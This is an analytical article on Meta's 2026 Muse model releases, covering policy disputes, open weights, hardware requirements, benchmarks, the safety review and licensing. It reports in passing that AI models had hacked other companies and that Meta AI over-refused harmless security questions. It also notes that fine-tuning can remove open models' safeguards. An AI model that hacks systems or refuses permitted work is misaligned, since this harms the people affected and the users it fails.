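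The historical record is also weaker evidence than he suggests, because lack of skill has partly stopped attackers, and Meta could not rule out that Muse Spark would make up for it.

The general reply also doesn't fit the theory very well. If safety depends on the authorities having more computing power and sometimes better models than everyone else, it does not come from giving everyone the same technology. Zuckerberg may be right that concentrated control of AI is dangerous too, but that is a reason to spread the technology where the risks are tolerable. Meta still has to find out whether the risks are tolerable for each model.

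### Access without control

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has argued for decentralised AI for decades, liked the essay's aim but not the plan. If every personal AI runs on Meta's servers and under Meta's licences, he wrote, people get access but Meta keeps the power. He called this "home ownership in a company town", according to Shimabukuro (2026), who used Anthropic's Claude to help write the summary.

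Open weights are Meta's best answer, because nobody else can change or switch off a copy of Glimmer on a person's own computer. But Glimmer scored 35 on the Intelligence Index, while Muse Spark 1.2, which Meta was then running only on its own servers, scored 57. Most of what Zuckerberg says about distribution also concerns services, with free versions for billions of people and an auction for those who want to pay for more computing power.

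He acknowledges a harder problem. An AI that improves itself might learn to get a hundred times more intelligence out of each unit of electricity, and a lab with a small share of the world's computers could then outweigh everyone else combined. He proposes that Meta and like-minded companies build so many data centres that most computing serves people's own goals. The balance of power would then depend on who owns the computers, and someone with a set of weights and one graphics card would have little influence over it.

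The Associated Press article *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) collected other reactions. Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future agreed that open-source AI was important, but thought only Meta would benefit if everyone used its systems, even fully open ones. His claim is too strong for Glimmer, which any competitor can build on for free. Techdirt's *Zuckerberg Is Right About Open, Decentralized AI* (2026) similarly supported the idea but called Zuckerberg "the last person you should trust to deliver it".

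Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, rejected the whole approach. AI models, including one of Meta's, had recently hacked other companies, and he asked why Meta thought anyone could control something far more capable. He wanted governments to pause advanced AI development. Newton reported that Dawn Song, Meta's vice president of AI research, had joined more than 1,100 employees of AI companies in asking the US government for a way to slow development.

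In *The Future is for Everyone Meta*, the developer Daly complained of a false choice between control by an elite and distribution by Meta. Governments could also, for instance, require independent audits or make companies pay for the harm their products cause. Zuckerberg (2026) mentioned both liability and outside evaluators in a September post on X, but as reasons to trust the labs to regulate themselves. He added that Meta had delayed "shipping Muse" for several months to work on safety and security, but did not specify which Muse product he meant.

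### What Meta committed itself to

Zuckerberg praises openness in the essay but makes only one commitment about weights: "we will resume releasing some open source models soon." He did not say how many models Meta would release or how it would choose them. Meta made the promise about Muse Spark 1.2 in its accompanying announcement.

He linked the resumption to Meta Superintelligence Labs now being "up and running". eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* (2026) reported that Meta had earlier declined to release Muse Spark's weights because of safety concerns. Both reasons may have played a part, but the essay does not explain how Meta dealt with the biological risks that Wang described.

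Zuckerberg also accepted that labs might spend longer on new risks when America had a lead of more than a few months, and that the government might need exclusive use of an advanced system for a time. Otherwise he opposed delay, warning that slowing American releases by even a month could endanger the country's lead.

The most concrete change was that Meta's independent directors would approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each model met them. This was an improvement, as outside reviewers had criticised Meta in July for giving the board no such role. But Zuckerberg did not say whether the board could stop a release. He also acknowledged that Meta is a "founder-controlled company", which means he can replace the directors who would oversee him.

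### The dispute over distillation

Zuckerberg also asked the US government to protect distillation. OpenAI and Anthropic had lobbied the government for help against companies that distil models on a large scale, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). Anthropic had accused DeepSeek of doing this, and the Trump administration had promised to crack down on Chinese companies that used the technique to copy American models.

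Zuckerberg answered that people should be able to "learn from anything you can observe". He argued that all AI models derive from human knowledge and that open models improve by learning from one another. He thought America could not lead in open models if it restricted itself.

That principle applies equally to very different cases. Nobody objects to Meta distilling Glimmer from its own Muse Spark. Meta also lists generating training data for other models among Glimmer's intended uses, so in this case it gives others the permission it wants for itself. OpenAI and Anthropic objected to companies that query a closed model millions of times to reproduce abilities its owner paid to develop.

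Newton saw self-interest in the proposal, because legal protection would let Meta train on the frontier labs' work. Meta was behind them at the time, so it had more to gain than lose. The labs' best counterargument is in Zuckerberg's own essay, where he writes that a lead of even two months is "incredibly valuable". Distillation can shorten such a lead. It would also shorten America's lead over China, which he wants to protect with chip export controls. His best defence is that an American ban would bind American companies more reliably than Chinese ones.

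The dispute over open weights is separate, though the two disputes are often conflated. eWeek noted that Anthropic did not support banning open-weight models but wanted stricter safety tests for the more capable ones.

### Muse Spark 1.3

On 2 September Meta released Muse Spark 1.3, again without its weights. *Introducing Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) reported gains in coding and agentic tasks. Developers could use the model through the paid API and Muse Code, Meta's programming tool. Meta held back the model's most intensive reasoning mode until it had finished more safety tests.

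Wang called the model Meta's biggest jump in performance yet. He considered it competitive with Claude Fable 5.1, better at coding than GPT-5.6 Sol, and ahead of every current Chinese model, according to Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*. Meta's scorecard compared the model with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, so it did not directly support his claim about Fable.

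Meta still planned to open version 1.2 but had not decided whether to open 1.3. So three weeks after the essay, the model it had promised to release was no longer its best. If Wang was right about the Chinese models, 1.3 was also the first Muse model better than those developers could download from China. In that case, Meta could not have defended releasing 1.3 by pointing to stronger open models, as it had with Glimmer.

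### The EU's exemption and Meta's training data

Constantin connected the undecided release of the weights with European law. Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for regulators, inform companies that build on their models, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of their training data. Developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights and architecture are exempt from the first two duties.

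The exemption makes sense because publishing a model already gives outsiders much of the information that the documents would contain. It does not apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause large-scale harm. Publishing such a model does not make it safer, so its developer must still document it, as well as test it, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. The law presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the threshold in Meta's framework.

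Glimmer has a suitable licence and may well be below the limit. Meta would have needed about 56 trillion training tokens to reach the limit, by the usual estimate of six calculations per parameter per token, but it has not published the number it used. A frontier model such as Muse Spark 1.3 would probably be above the limit, so opening it would not spare Meta the paperwork. The exemption therefore gives the company little reason to open its best models.

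The duty to summarise training data applies to both open and closed models. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, assessed Meta's summary for the original Muse Spark in July. It gave the summary 53.61% for transparency, a C, and 48.64% for usefulness, a D+. One sentence in the lab's notes refers to a different model and was apparently left over from another assessment, but the scores are listed under Muse Spark.

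Meta scored 86% for transparency and 100% for usefulness on user data, and 56% and 24% on data collected from the web. Its worst result was for synthetic and other data, with 16% for transparency and zero for usefulness. Synthetic data includes the outputs of other AI models, so readers would look there for any distillation. Meta's summary disclosed too little in that part for readers to tell whether the company had used rivals' open models to help train Avocado, as Bloomberg's unnamed sources had said in 2025.

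## Muse Spark Open and the models Meta withheld, October 2026

At the start of October, Meta had still not released the Muse Spark 1.2 weights it had promised in August. On October 12 it launched two stronger models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, and kept both closed. On October 15 it released the promised weights as Muse Spark Open.

### Muse Wonder

According to Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026), the two Wonder models are the company's most capable. Developers could use Muse Wonder through the paid API and in Muse Code, but only Muse Code subscribers could use Muse Wonder Full. Meta planned to bring Wonder to its Muse app, starting with paying subscribers.

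Meta designed both models for agents that work on a person's behalf, and emphasised two abilities. "Active Memory" means the model carries information about a user from one conversation to the next and brings it up when relevant. If someone mentioned a nut allergy in March, the model should account for it when planning a dinner in October. "Active Focus" means the model keeps working on a hard task, tries another approach when one fails, and checks with the user before doing anything important.

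Meta trained the models at Prometheus, its gigawatt-scale data centre. Both start from a larger pretrained model than Muse Spark 1.3 does. Meta intends to use Wonder to develop specialised models for everyone who uses the Muse app, so Wonder, though closed, may help train other models, as Muse Spark helped train Glimmer.

### Why Meta kept Wonder closed

Wang said that Meta generally does not open its most advanced models but would keep releasing good open ones. His reasons are reported slightly differently. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026), which relied on Bloomberg, gives them as "security and performance". The Chinese technology site IT之家, which relied on The Next Web, gives them as safety and the frontier of capability. "Safety" is probably closer to what Wang meant, since he had cited biological risks when explaining why the first Muse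 Spark was closed.

The second reason is hard to interpret. If Wang meant that a more capable model may be more dangerous, he was repeating his first reason. He may instead have meant that such a model may be worth more to Meta's customers and competitors, which would be a polite way of giving the commercial reason.

Wang's "generally" is the more informative word because it describes a preference that exists before any safety test. Under Meta's safety rules, the company tests each model and decides from the results whether it may release the weights. The rules permit releases but never require them, so the preference doesn't break them, but it means a good safety result would not be enough to open Meta's best model. It also goes further than the April report, in which Axios' sources said only that *some* of the largest models would stay proprietary.

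IT之家 wrote that Wang's position was the complete opposite of Zuckerberg's complaint, five weeks earlier, about labs that hold back their models. That is too harsh, because anyone with access to Meta's API could pay to use Muse Wonder. But Meta gave grounds for the comparison when it wrote in its announcement of Muse Spark Open that "we want everyone to have access to the best models", three days after launching two better models without releasing their weights.

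According to Kitson, Wang also expected open-source AI to dominate the industry and wanted it to stay centred in the United States. He assumed that Chinese developers would use Muse Spark Open and considered that a good thing. This is a more relaxed answer than one might have expected from him to the objection that China can download American models too. But Muse Spark Open trails the best Chinese models in coding, which makes it easier to be relaxed about sharing it, and Wang would have had more to lose by giving away Wonder.

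### An open version of Muse Spark 1.2

Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion of them, about 5%, for each token. It can take in up to a million tokens at once, roughly 750,000 English words, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). Voorhees noted in *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open, an Over 800 Billion Parameter Model* (2026) that it is built from "experts", like Llama 4. It accepts text, images, audio and video, and Meta built it mainly for programming and long tasks that an agent carries out in many steps.

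Meta published no such figures in April, when it called the first Muse Spark "small and fast by design." It has not said whether that version was as big as this one. If it was, the model Meta called "small" had twice as many parameters as Llama 4 Maverick, though still well under half as many as Behemoth.

The name Muse Spark Open doesn't show which version of Muse Spark the weights come from, and the timing of the release caused some confusion because Muse Spark 1.3, a better model, had already been out for six weeks. According to *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026), many observers suspected that Meta had damaged Muse Spark Open while making it safer.

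Lambert thought it much more likely that Meta had started from version 1.2, and the evidence supports this. Wang had said in August that Meta was preparing to open 1.2, and PyTorch published a post by Meta engineers titled "Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights". Riley (2026) also names 1.2 as the starting point in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work*. If so, the extra safety training lowered the model's score on Artificial Analysis' index by just one point, so Meta had not damaged the model.

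According to the same PyTorch post, Muse Spark Open and Muse Spark 1.3 share a base model, so they differ only in the training that came after pretraining. Outsiders now have the expensive part of a model that Meta still keeps closed. With enough skill and computing power, they could try to train it towards 1.3's level, but they would not have Meta's data or methods for the later stages.

Meta launched Muse Spark 1.2 in the first ten days of August, so developers waited about ten weeks for the weights. Meta had promised the weights within weeks, and by the time it released them it had replaced the model twice, first with 1.3 and then with Wonder. The delay was still short by the standards of the April plan, in which "eventually" could have meant years.

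| Model | Launched | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | 8 April | Not released |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 9 July | Not released |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | Early August | Released 15 October, with extra safety training |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 2 September | Undecided at launch |
| Muse Wonder and Wonder Full | 12 October | Kept closed |

Meta seems to have a policy of opening a model once a better one is ready to sell. The three days between Wonder and Muse Spark Open are weak evidence of this, however, because Meta already had a better closed model in September and could have opened 1.2 then. The additional safety training may have taken the extra weeks. Competition may also explain the date. Lambert points out that Reflection, an American start-up, and the French company Mistral both announced strong models that week, and that Meta released its weights before either of them.

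### Running the model on two Macs

Meta advertised Muse Spark Open as the first model of its class that people could run on a desk, using two Apple Mac Studio computers with M5 Ultra chips. Each computer can have up to 512 gigabytes of memory, shared by its main and graphics processors, for a total of 1,024. Whether the model fits depends on how many bits each weight takes up. At 16 bits, its 816 billion weights need 1,632 gigabytes, and at 8 bits they need 816.

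To produce each token, the computer has to read all the active weights from memory, which limits its speed however quickly it calculates. The M5 Ultra can read 1,200 gigabytes per second. At 8 bits each, the 42 billion active weights take up 42 gigabytes, so one chip can produce at most about 29 tokens per second (1,200 ÷ 42).

| Bits per weight | Memory for all the weights | Macs needed | Data read per token | Speed limit with one chip reading |
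|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1,632 GB | Four | 84 GB | 14 tokens per second |
| 8 | 816 GB | Two | 42 GB | 29 tokens per second |
| 4 | 408 GB | One, just | 21 GB | 57 tokens per second |

Meta's statement that two machines can hold the whole model is true at 8 bits per weight or fewer, but not at 16. At 8 bits, 208 gigabytes remain for the operating system and the model's working record of the conversation, which grows as the conversation gets longer. The 4-bit weights alone would fit on one Mac, but compressed files also store numbers for scaling the weights back up. If these added half a bit per weight, the file would grow by 51 gigabytes and leave only about 53 for everything else.

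With two Macs, the limit also depends on how they share the work. In a pipeline, the first machine holds the first half of the network's layers and the second holds the rest. Each token passes through one and then the other, so only one machine is reading at a time and the limit at 8 bits is still 29 tokens per second. In tensor parallelism, each machine holds part of every layer and both read at once. That doubles the limit to 57 tokens per second, but the machines have to exchange results over a cable at every layer, which takes time.

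Apple measured both arrangements on two Macs, and tensor parallelism on four. Apple's *Local and Distributed Large LLM Inference with MLX and RDMA* (2026) reports over 36 tokens per second for the four-machine cluster. Apple's chart shows the two-machine and four-machine results together, so they probably used the same weights. Those weights were probably 8-bit or smaller, because 16-bit weights would not fit on two machines. At 8 bits, the limit for four machines reading at once is 114 tokens per second. Apple reached about a third of the limit, or less if it used 4-bit weights. The rest of the time presumably went on communication between the machines, calculation, and reading the record of the conversation.

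Two Macs would be slower than four. If four produce 36 tokens per second, two sharing every layer should produce between 18 and 36, because doubling the number of machines is unlikely to more than double the speed. Apple compares its result with human reading speed, which is the right standard for a chatbot but less relevant to an agent that writes code for its own use. A 100,000-token job would take about 46 minutes at 36 tokens per second and about an hour and a half at 18.

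Apple also tested the model with 8,192 tokens of context, less than 1% of Muse Spark Open's maximum. Someone who gave it a large codebase would have to wait while it processed the code, and would then probably get slower answers.

Meta demonstrated the two-Mac setup with Muse Code. The model fixed bugs and added features in Ice Cubes, an open-source app for the social network Mastodon. It also operated the video editor DaVinci Resolve, going through footage frame by frame to find the best moments and crop them for a vertical screen. Meta didn't say in its announcement how often such tasks failed or how long they took.

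Hardly anyone could have repeated them on the day of the release. Apple's product page gave "late October" for the 512-gigabyte M5 Ultra model, according to MacStories' *The Potential of M6 and M5 Ultra for Local AI on macOS*. The same article reports running a smaller Chinese model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on a single Mac Studio of the previous generation at an average of 35 tokens per second. Lambert put Muse Spark Open's performance near that of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a later version. If the later version is about as easy to run, a person who wants a capable model at home can get one with much less equipment.

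Most users will rent computing power rather than run the model on their own machines. The weights would fit on six data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes each at 4 bits per weight, or on eleven at 8 bits. Seven companies, including Groq, Together AI and Fireworks AI, offered the model through their own APIs on the first day. Their customers can change provider, which Muse Wonder's customers can't.

### The launch benchmarks

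Wang called Muse Spark Open "the most capable US open-weight model to date". The Straits Times' *Meta unveils new ‘open’ AI model to rival Chinese competition* (2026) reported that Meta also claimed the model matched and in some cases beat similar Chinese models. The scores below come from Meta's own table, as Riley reported it.

| Test | What it measures | Muse Spark Open | Rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
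| JobBench | Work by AI agents | 61.8 | Inkling 31.1, Nemotron 3 Ultra 27.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Coding from a command line | 76.4 | Kimi K3 85; GLM 5.3 and Qwen3.8 also higher |
| MCP-Atlas | Finding and using the right software tools | 89.2 | All lower |

The claim about American models is the safer of the two. On JobBench, Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra scored at most about half as high as Muse Spark Open. Lambert, who follows open models closely and has criticised Meta's licences, also thought Muse Spark Open was the strongest American open model "by quite some margin".

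Muse Spark Open had mixed results against Chinese models. It did best on MCP-Atlas, in which a model gets a task in plain language and has to work out which of 220 tools to use, and in what order. Muse Spark 1.1 had already come first on Scale AI's leaderboard for this test in July.

Three Chinese models scored higher than Muse Spark Open on Terminal-Bench, even though Meta's engineers describe it as "coding-optimized". Moonshot had released Kimi K3, which led by almost nine points, three months earlier, on 16 July. An American company that wanted the best open model for programming in October, whatever its origin, would still have chosen a Chinese one.

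### The gap to Muse Wonder

Meta's launch post compares Muse Wonder and Wonder Full with other companies' frontier models on a broad set of tests, and links to a report with the details. IT之家 and Kitson both wrote incorrectly that Meta had published no performance data for Muse Wonder.

In Lambert's rough ranking on traditional benchmarks, the Wonder models were behind only Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and about level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He put Muse Spark Open above GLM 5.2 but behind GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3. So in the same week Meta had a closed model near the top of the field and an open one slightly behind the best open models.

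Part of this gap may be hard for outsiders to close. Meta tested Muse Spark 1.3 and Muse Wonder Full on tasks it had focused on in the later stages of training and on tasks it had not. It let each model reason for different lengths of time and plotted one set of scores against the other. Given its scores on the familiar tasks, Wonder Full did better on the unfamiliar ones than Muse Spark 1.3's results would have predicted. Meta attributes this to Wonder Full's larger base model.

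Muse Spark Open has the same base as 1.3, so it probably has the same disadvantage. A company could fine-tune it to match Wonder at a task such as processing insurance claims and still find it worse at handling unusual requests it wasn't trained for. Meta chose the tasks in both groups, and nobody can check the comparison without access to both models, but it plausibly describes what a developer gives up by using the smaller model.

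### What Meta released and what it kept

Meta worked with Apple and other software developers so that the model would run on the most common inference programs from the first day. Along with the weights, it published kernels, the small programs that carry out individual operations on a graphics chip. Meta's engineers wrote them in Helion, a language that lets the same kernel run on chips from different makers. PyTorch reports that these kernels ran between 1.03 and 3.95 times as fast as kernels written specifically for Nvidia's chips.

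The gain for the whole model was much smaller, 3% on AMD's MI350 chip. The two figures are compatible, because making an operation four times as fast saves only 3% of the total running time if the operation took up 4% of it. Companies that don't use Nvidia chips probably benefit most, since they would otherwise have to write their own kernels.

Meta added Muse Spark Open to TorchTitan, a free tool for training large models, so developers can fine-tune it on examples of good answers or with reinforcement learning. Few developers have the hardware to do this. Muse Spark Open has 27 times as many parameters as Muse Glimmer. If Hugging Face's hardware estimate for Glimmer scales with parameter count, light fine-tuning of Muse Spark Open would take about 27 Nvidia H100 chips and full fine-tuning more than 200.

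Meta released the weights and the code to run them, which also revealed the architecture it had kept secret in April. It withheld some of what went into the model. The last column of the table compares each part with what Axios reported in April. The entries marked as inference are guesses, because Axios never said which "pieces" its sources meant and Meta has not clarified this since.

| Part | October 2026 | Match with the April report |
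|---|---|---|
| Weights of Muse Spark Open | Released | The promised open version |
| Inference code and kernels | Released | Not mentioned |
| Support for fine-tuning | Released | Not mentioned |
| Meta's filters and monitoring | Withheld | Probably "pieces" (inference) |
| Tools that run on Meta's servers, such as its search of Instagram posts | Withheld | Possibly "pieces" (inference) |
| Training data and the code for Meta's own training runs | Withheld | Possibly "pieces" (inference) |
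| Muse Spark 1.3 | Withheld | No clear match |
| Muse Wonder and Wonder Full | Withheld | Some of the largest models (inference, but a close fit) |

The filters are the best candidate for the "pieces", because they are part of the product that Meta's own users get and developers who download the model do not. Meta gave Muse Spark Open its extra safety training precisely because it would have to work without them. According to the model card, which Lambert quotes, developers should still add guardrails of their own. (Meta published its safety results and a new licence with the model.)

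Training data and code fit less well because withholding them was not new. However, Axios' source may have been listing everything Meta would keep to itself.

Meta kept the parts of the model that handle images and sound, despite a worry in April that it would remove them. There is no sign that it removed experts or skipped the later stages of training, as SiliconANGLE had guessed it might. The open model went through one more round of training than the closed one.

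That extra round means developers got a slightly different model from the one Meta had been selling as Muse Spark 1.2. Unlike with Llama 4 Maverick, Meta told them about the difference in the announcement.

Muse Spark 1.3 fits neither of Axios' categories. It is a complete model, so it is hardly a "piece", and it has the same base as Muse Spark Open, so Meta can't have withheld it for being larger. Zuckerberg's July 2025 argument that few people could run the biggest models wouldn't apply either, because anyone with the hardware for the open model could also run 1.3. Wang's rule about the most advanced models would have covered 1.3 in September, but by mid-October Wonder had replaced it as Meta's best model.

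## The safety review and licence of Muse Spark Open

Meta's announcement of Muse Spark Open included three short paragraphs on safety. The company said the model had gone through extra safety training, had shown "strong safeguards", and "met the thresholds our framework requires for release". More detailed results were in the model card, and Meta said a full evaluation report would be "available soon".

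Meta appears not to have published that report by early December, seven weeks after the release. The report on the first Muse Spark took 20 days, and Meta could still have fixed a mistake in that model because it stayed on the company's servers. Meta could not take Muse Spark Open back even if the report revealed a problem, because Unsloth, the start-up that also reposted Muse Glimmer, already offers a converted copy for home computers, *Muse-Spark-Open-816B-A42B-GGUF*.

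### The Superintelligence Scaling Framework

In October, Meta called its rules the "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework". In July, it had assessed Muse Spark 1.1 under its April rules, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework. The new framework very probably replaces the old one, because it serves the same purpose and Meta cited no other in October.

The change's effect on open weights is less clear. The announcement says only that the framework covers "the most severe risks" and sets thresholds for release. It doesn't list changes from April or give the thresholds.

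The April rules allowed an open release only if the risk left after safeguards was moderate or lower, and they required Meta to consider attackers who retrain the model. If Meta kept both conditions, "met the thresholds" would mean that it had considered what people could do with a retrained Muse Spark Open and found the risk tolerable. If Meta dropped the second condition, the phrase might mean only that the model refuses most dangerous requests as long as nobody tampers with it.

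The April rules would certainly have required a review of Muse Spark Open. They covered any model likely to match one that Meta had already judged dangerous without safeguards, and Muse Spark Open is a later version of such a model. Its training probably did not reach the rules' other threshold for review, 10²⁶ calculations. By the usual estimate of six calculations per active parameter per token, a model with 42 billion active parameters would need about 400 trillion training tokens to reach that threshold, probably far more than Meta used.

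Zuckerberg promised in August that Meta's independent directors would approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each model met them. The announcement of Muse Spark Open doesn't mention the directors, although the model was by far the most capable whose weights Meta had released and so an obvious occasion to show the process working.

### The likely risk ratings

Meta did not announce separate ratings for biology, hacking and loss of control. Judging by its earlier reports, the open model probably rated "high" in both biology and hacking before safeguards. Meta could not rule out a high rating in either area for Muse Spark 1.1, and the open model is based on the stronger version 1.2, which scored 57 on Artificial Analysis' index, compared with 51 for 1.1.

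The extra safety training would not have lowered these ratings, because training a model to refuse affects only the rating after safeguards. Muse Spark Open's rating after safeguards was presumably "moderate or lower", because Meta's April rules would not have permitted the release otherwise.

Muse Spark and Muse Spark 1.1 also had that final rating, but Meta reached it partly by taking into account the filters and monitoring on its own servers. For Muse Spark Open, Meta could consider only the safeguards built into the weights. If the new rules are as strict as the old ones, the same rating was much harder to reach.

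### Training a model to work without filters

Without Meta's filters, the model itself has to refuse dangerous requests. Meta's engineers wrote for PyTorch that the additional training makes the model "more robust against misuse as a standalone model without system guardrails".

The model's own refusals are useful to a company that builds it into a product. If a school made a chemistry tutor with Muse Spark Open but forgot to install a filter, the model should still refuse to tell a pupil how to make a nerve agent. The model card, as Lambert quotes it, still recommends additional guardrails suited to each use.

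The extra training may do little against an attacker who retrains the model, and Meta's announcement doesn't mention any test of a retrained version.

Such a test would be especially relevant because Meta provided retraining tools on release day. Most people will use them for harmless purposes, such as teaching the model a company's programming style, but others could use them to train it to stop refusing harmful requests. Researchers have repeatedly found that further training can remove the safeguards of open-weight models, and Meta has announced nothing to suggest that this one is an exception. The main obstacle is the cost of hardware, since even light fine-tuning of a model this large takes dozens of data-centre chips. That cost is more likely to stop a lone amateur than a well-funded group, and it no longer protects people once someone shares a retrained copy.

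Meta's engineers also called Muse Spark Open "a top open source choice for safety". This may well be true, since competing models have had weak safeguards. In Meta's tests of the first Muse Spark, Kimi K2.5 refused only about a fifth of the requests related to biological weapons, and DeepSeek-R1 refused even fewer. But both are older than the models that Muse Spark Open competes with. The claim also concerns how the model behaves as released, which matters less to a terrorist, who could modify it, than to the school.

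The outside results that Lambert discusses measure ability, so the one-point drop on Artificial Analysis' index doesn't show how well the refusals work or whether the model lost any dangerous knowledge. Safety training usually teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests but leaves the knowledge in place, and removing the refusals can make that knowledge usable again.

The index also doesn't show whether the model became too cautious. In April, Meta AI had refused up to 30% of harmless questions about computer security, more than the bare model did. If Meta trained some of the filters' caution into Muse Spark Open, security professionals may find it annoying to use, and they are among the people with a good reason to retrain it.

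Outsiders could test the first Muse Spark only through access that Meta controlled, and could not retrain it. Any laboratory with enough chips can now test and retrain the open model and publish what it finds, which is an improvement since April. Meta makes a similar point in its announcement, describing open releases as "part of how safety work advances across the field". The benefit is real, but it doesn't easily justify releasing a model before the full report, because outsiders can only discover a problem once everyone has the weights.

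### Why Meta could open this version

Meta reportedly considered the first Muse Spark too risky to release openly, but six months later it released a more capable version. It has not publicly explained what changed.

Meta never published a test for open release, so the first model, Muse Spark, never failed one. Meta assessed it for deployment within Meta AI and did not consider malicious fine-tuning. Wang's remarks about biology gave a reason to be careful, but they did not establish that an open version would be unacceptable. In October, Meta said it had done, at least in some form, the assessment that was missing in April.

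The extra safety training is the only technical change to the model that Meta has announced. It would be a sufficient explanation if the danger came from people who use the model without modifying it. But open weights were originally treated differently because of the danger from people who retrain the model, and the extra training is a poor explanation if that is the concern.

Meta could also have removed dangerous material from the training data, a safeguard that tends to last longer than refusals. But Muse Spark Open shares its base model with Muse Spark 1.3, so Meta would have had to filter the data for both models. Meta filtered the first Muse Spark's pretraining data for safety and still could not rule out a high biology risk.

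I find the competition a more convincing explanation. In April, one unnamed open-weight model was already about as helpful as Muse Spark on Meta's weapons tasks. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, came close to the first Muse Spark's virology score in Meta's tests. By October, Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 were also ahead of Muse Spark Open in Lambert's general ranking. Someone who wanted a capable model without Meta's restrictions could already download one, so Meta's release probably added less danger than it would have in April.

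Meta had used this argument for Muse Glimmer, comparing that model with stronger open ones, but did not repeat it when announcing Muse Spark Open. The argument has two problems. General rankings are a rough guide to ability in biology, and a model that is worse at programming could still be more helpful to an attacker. The April rules also said that Meta should judge threats against a world without general-purpose AI, so the existence of a dangerous Chinese model would not justify releasing a dangerous American one. Meta may have changed that rule in the new framework, or it may have relied on uplift studies, in which the control group can use existing models.

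Muse Spark was Meta's best model in April, but by 15 October the company was selling Muse Wonder. This commercial change could explain why Meta was willing to open the older model, but not why doing so was safe.

All of these probably played a part. The safety training made the model presentable, releasing it added less risk because stronger open models existed, and Meta had less to lose because of Wonder. To show that the release was safe, and not only that it was no worse than what Moonshot had done, Meta would need to publish results for a version deliberately retrained to help with weapons, alongside results for Kimi K3 retrained in the same way.

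### The Muse Model License

Meta released the smaller Glimmer under Apache 2.0 but wrote new terms for Muse Spark Open. Meta describes them as "limited commercial terms, which allow many developers to use the model for free". According to Riley, developers pay nothing to adapt the model or to ship it inside their own software. Lambert says the licence permits internal research and internal applications.

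Anyone who builds a product on the model has to display a label, which Riley gives as "Built with Muse Spark Open" and Lambert shortens to "Built with Muse". Meta had the same kind of rule for Llama, and Lambert writes that almost no one complies with such rules.

Users also have to accept a list of forbidden uses, which includes military applications and critical infrastructure. The military ban seems inconsistent with Wang's support for national security work, since American defence contractors cannot use the model under the standard terms. Meta can still make separate agreements, so the ban's main effect may be that the military has to ask Meta first.

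A list like this does little for safety in the worst cases, because someone prepared to make a biological weapon will not be deterred by the prospect of breaching a contract. It has more effect on companies with something to lose, such as an electricity supplier that might otherwise let the model control part of its network. It also gives Meta grounds to complain when a known company misuses the model.

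### Who needs a separate agreement

Accounts of the revenue clause differ. Riley reports that a company needs a separate agreement only if it sells hosted access to the model and its gross revenue over 12 months exceeds $20 million. Lambert puts the limit at $20 million *a month* across the company's entire business, and applies it to companies "deploying the model", without limiting it to those that sell access.

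The two versions would affect quite different companies, as these invented examples show.

| Company | Under Riley's version | Under Lambert's version |
|---|---|---|
| A hosting company with revenue of $30 million a year sells access to the model | Needs an agreement | Does not (it earns $2.5 million a month) |
| A hosting start-up with $8 million a year sells access | Does not | Does not |
| A software company with $500 million a year builds the model into its accounting program | Does not | Needs an agreement (it earns about $42 million a month) |
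| A cloud company with $1 billion a year sells access | Needs an agreement | Needs an agreement |

Riley's version is probably right. It is more specific and fits his report that developers can ship the model in their own software for free. Lambert himself says other developers use such clauses to get a share of the revenue when companies resell access to a model, which is the case Riley describes.

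The monthly figure may come from Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2. That licence mentions $20 million in monthly revenue, according to *A new kind of badgeware license?*, Stef's post to an Open Source Initiative mailing list. But the clause only makes companies display the name "Kimi K2", and only if a product has more than 100 million monthly users or exceeds that revenue. Smaller users of Kimi K2 don't have to display anything, so Moonshot's label rule is milder than Meta's.

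If Riley is right, $20 million is a low limit for a hosting company. At the price that several hosts charged for Muse Spark Open, a customer who sends the model 800 million tokens a month and gets back 100 million pays $1,425 a month. About 1,170 such customers would bring in $20 million a year. A host could reach the limit even without these customers, because the clause seems to count all its revenue, not just what it earns from Meta's model.

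The clause also restricts different companies from those affected by the Llama licence, whose limit of 700 million monthly users applied to only a few technology giants. Under the new terms, as Riley reports them, one of those giants could build Muse Spark Open into its own app without paying, while a little-known hosting company would have to negotiate. This makes sense now that Meta sells access to its models, because the hosting company competes directly with Meta's API.

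Meta's announcement lists seven companies that offered the model from the first day, and calls several of them "partners". Those above the limit presumably have agreements with Meta. If the agreements give Meta a share of the revenue, that might help explain why five hosts began by charging the same price Meta had charged for Muse Spark 1.1, since a host that owes Meta part of each sale has less room to cut its price. This is a guess, because neither Meta nor the hosts appear to have published the terms.

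### Outputs and derived models

The licence still applies when someone changes the model or passes it on. Unsloth, for example, converted Meta's files but lists its copy under the Muse Model License. This is common for restricted licences, since otherwise anybody could avoid the terms by making a small change.

According to Lambert, the label, the revenue clause and the forbidden uses apply to the model's outputs as well as to derived models, so it is unclear whether developers can use Muse Spark Open to make synthetic training data without legal risk.

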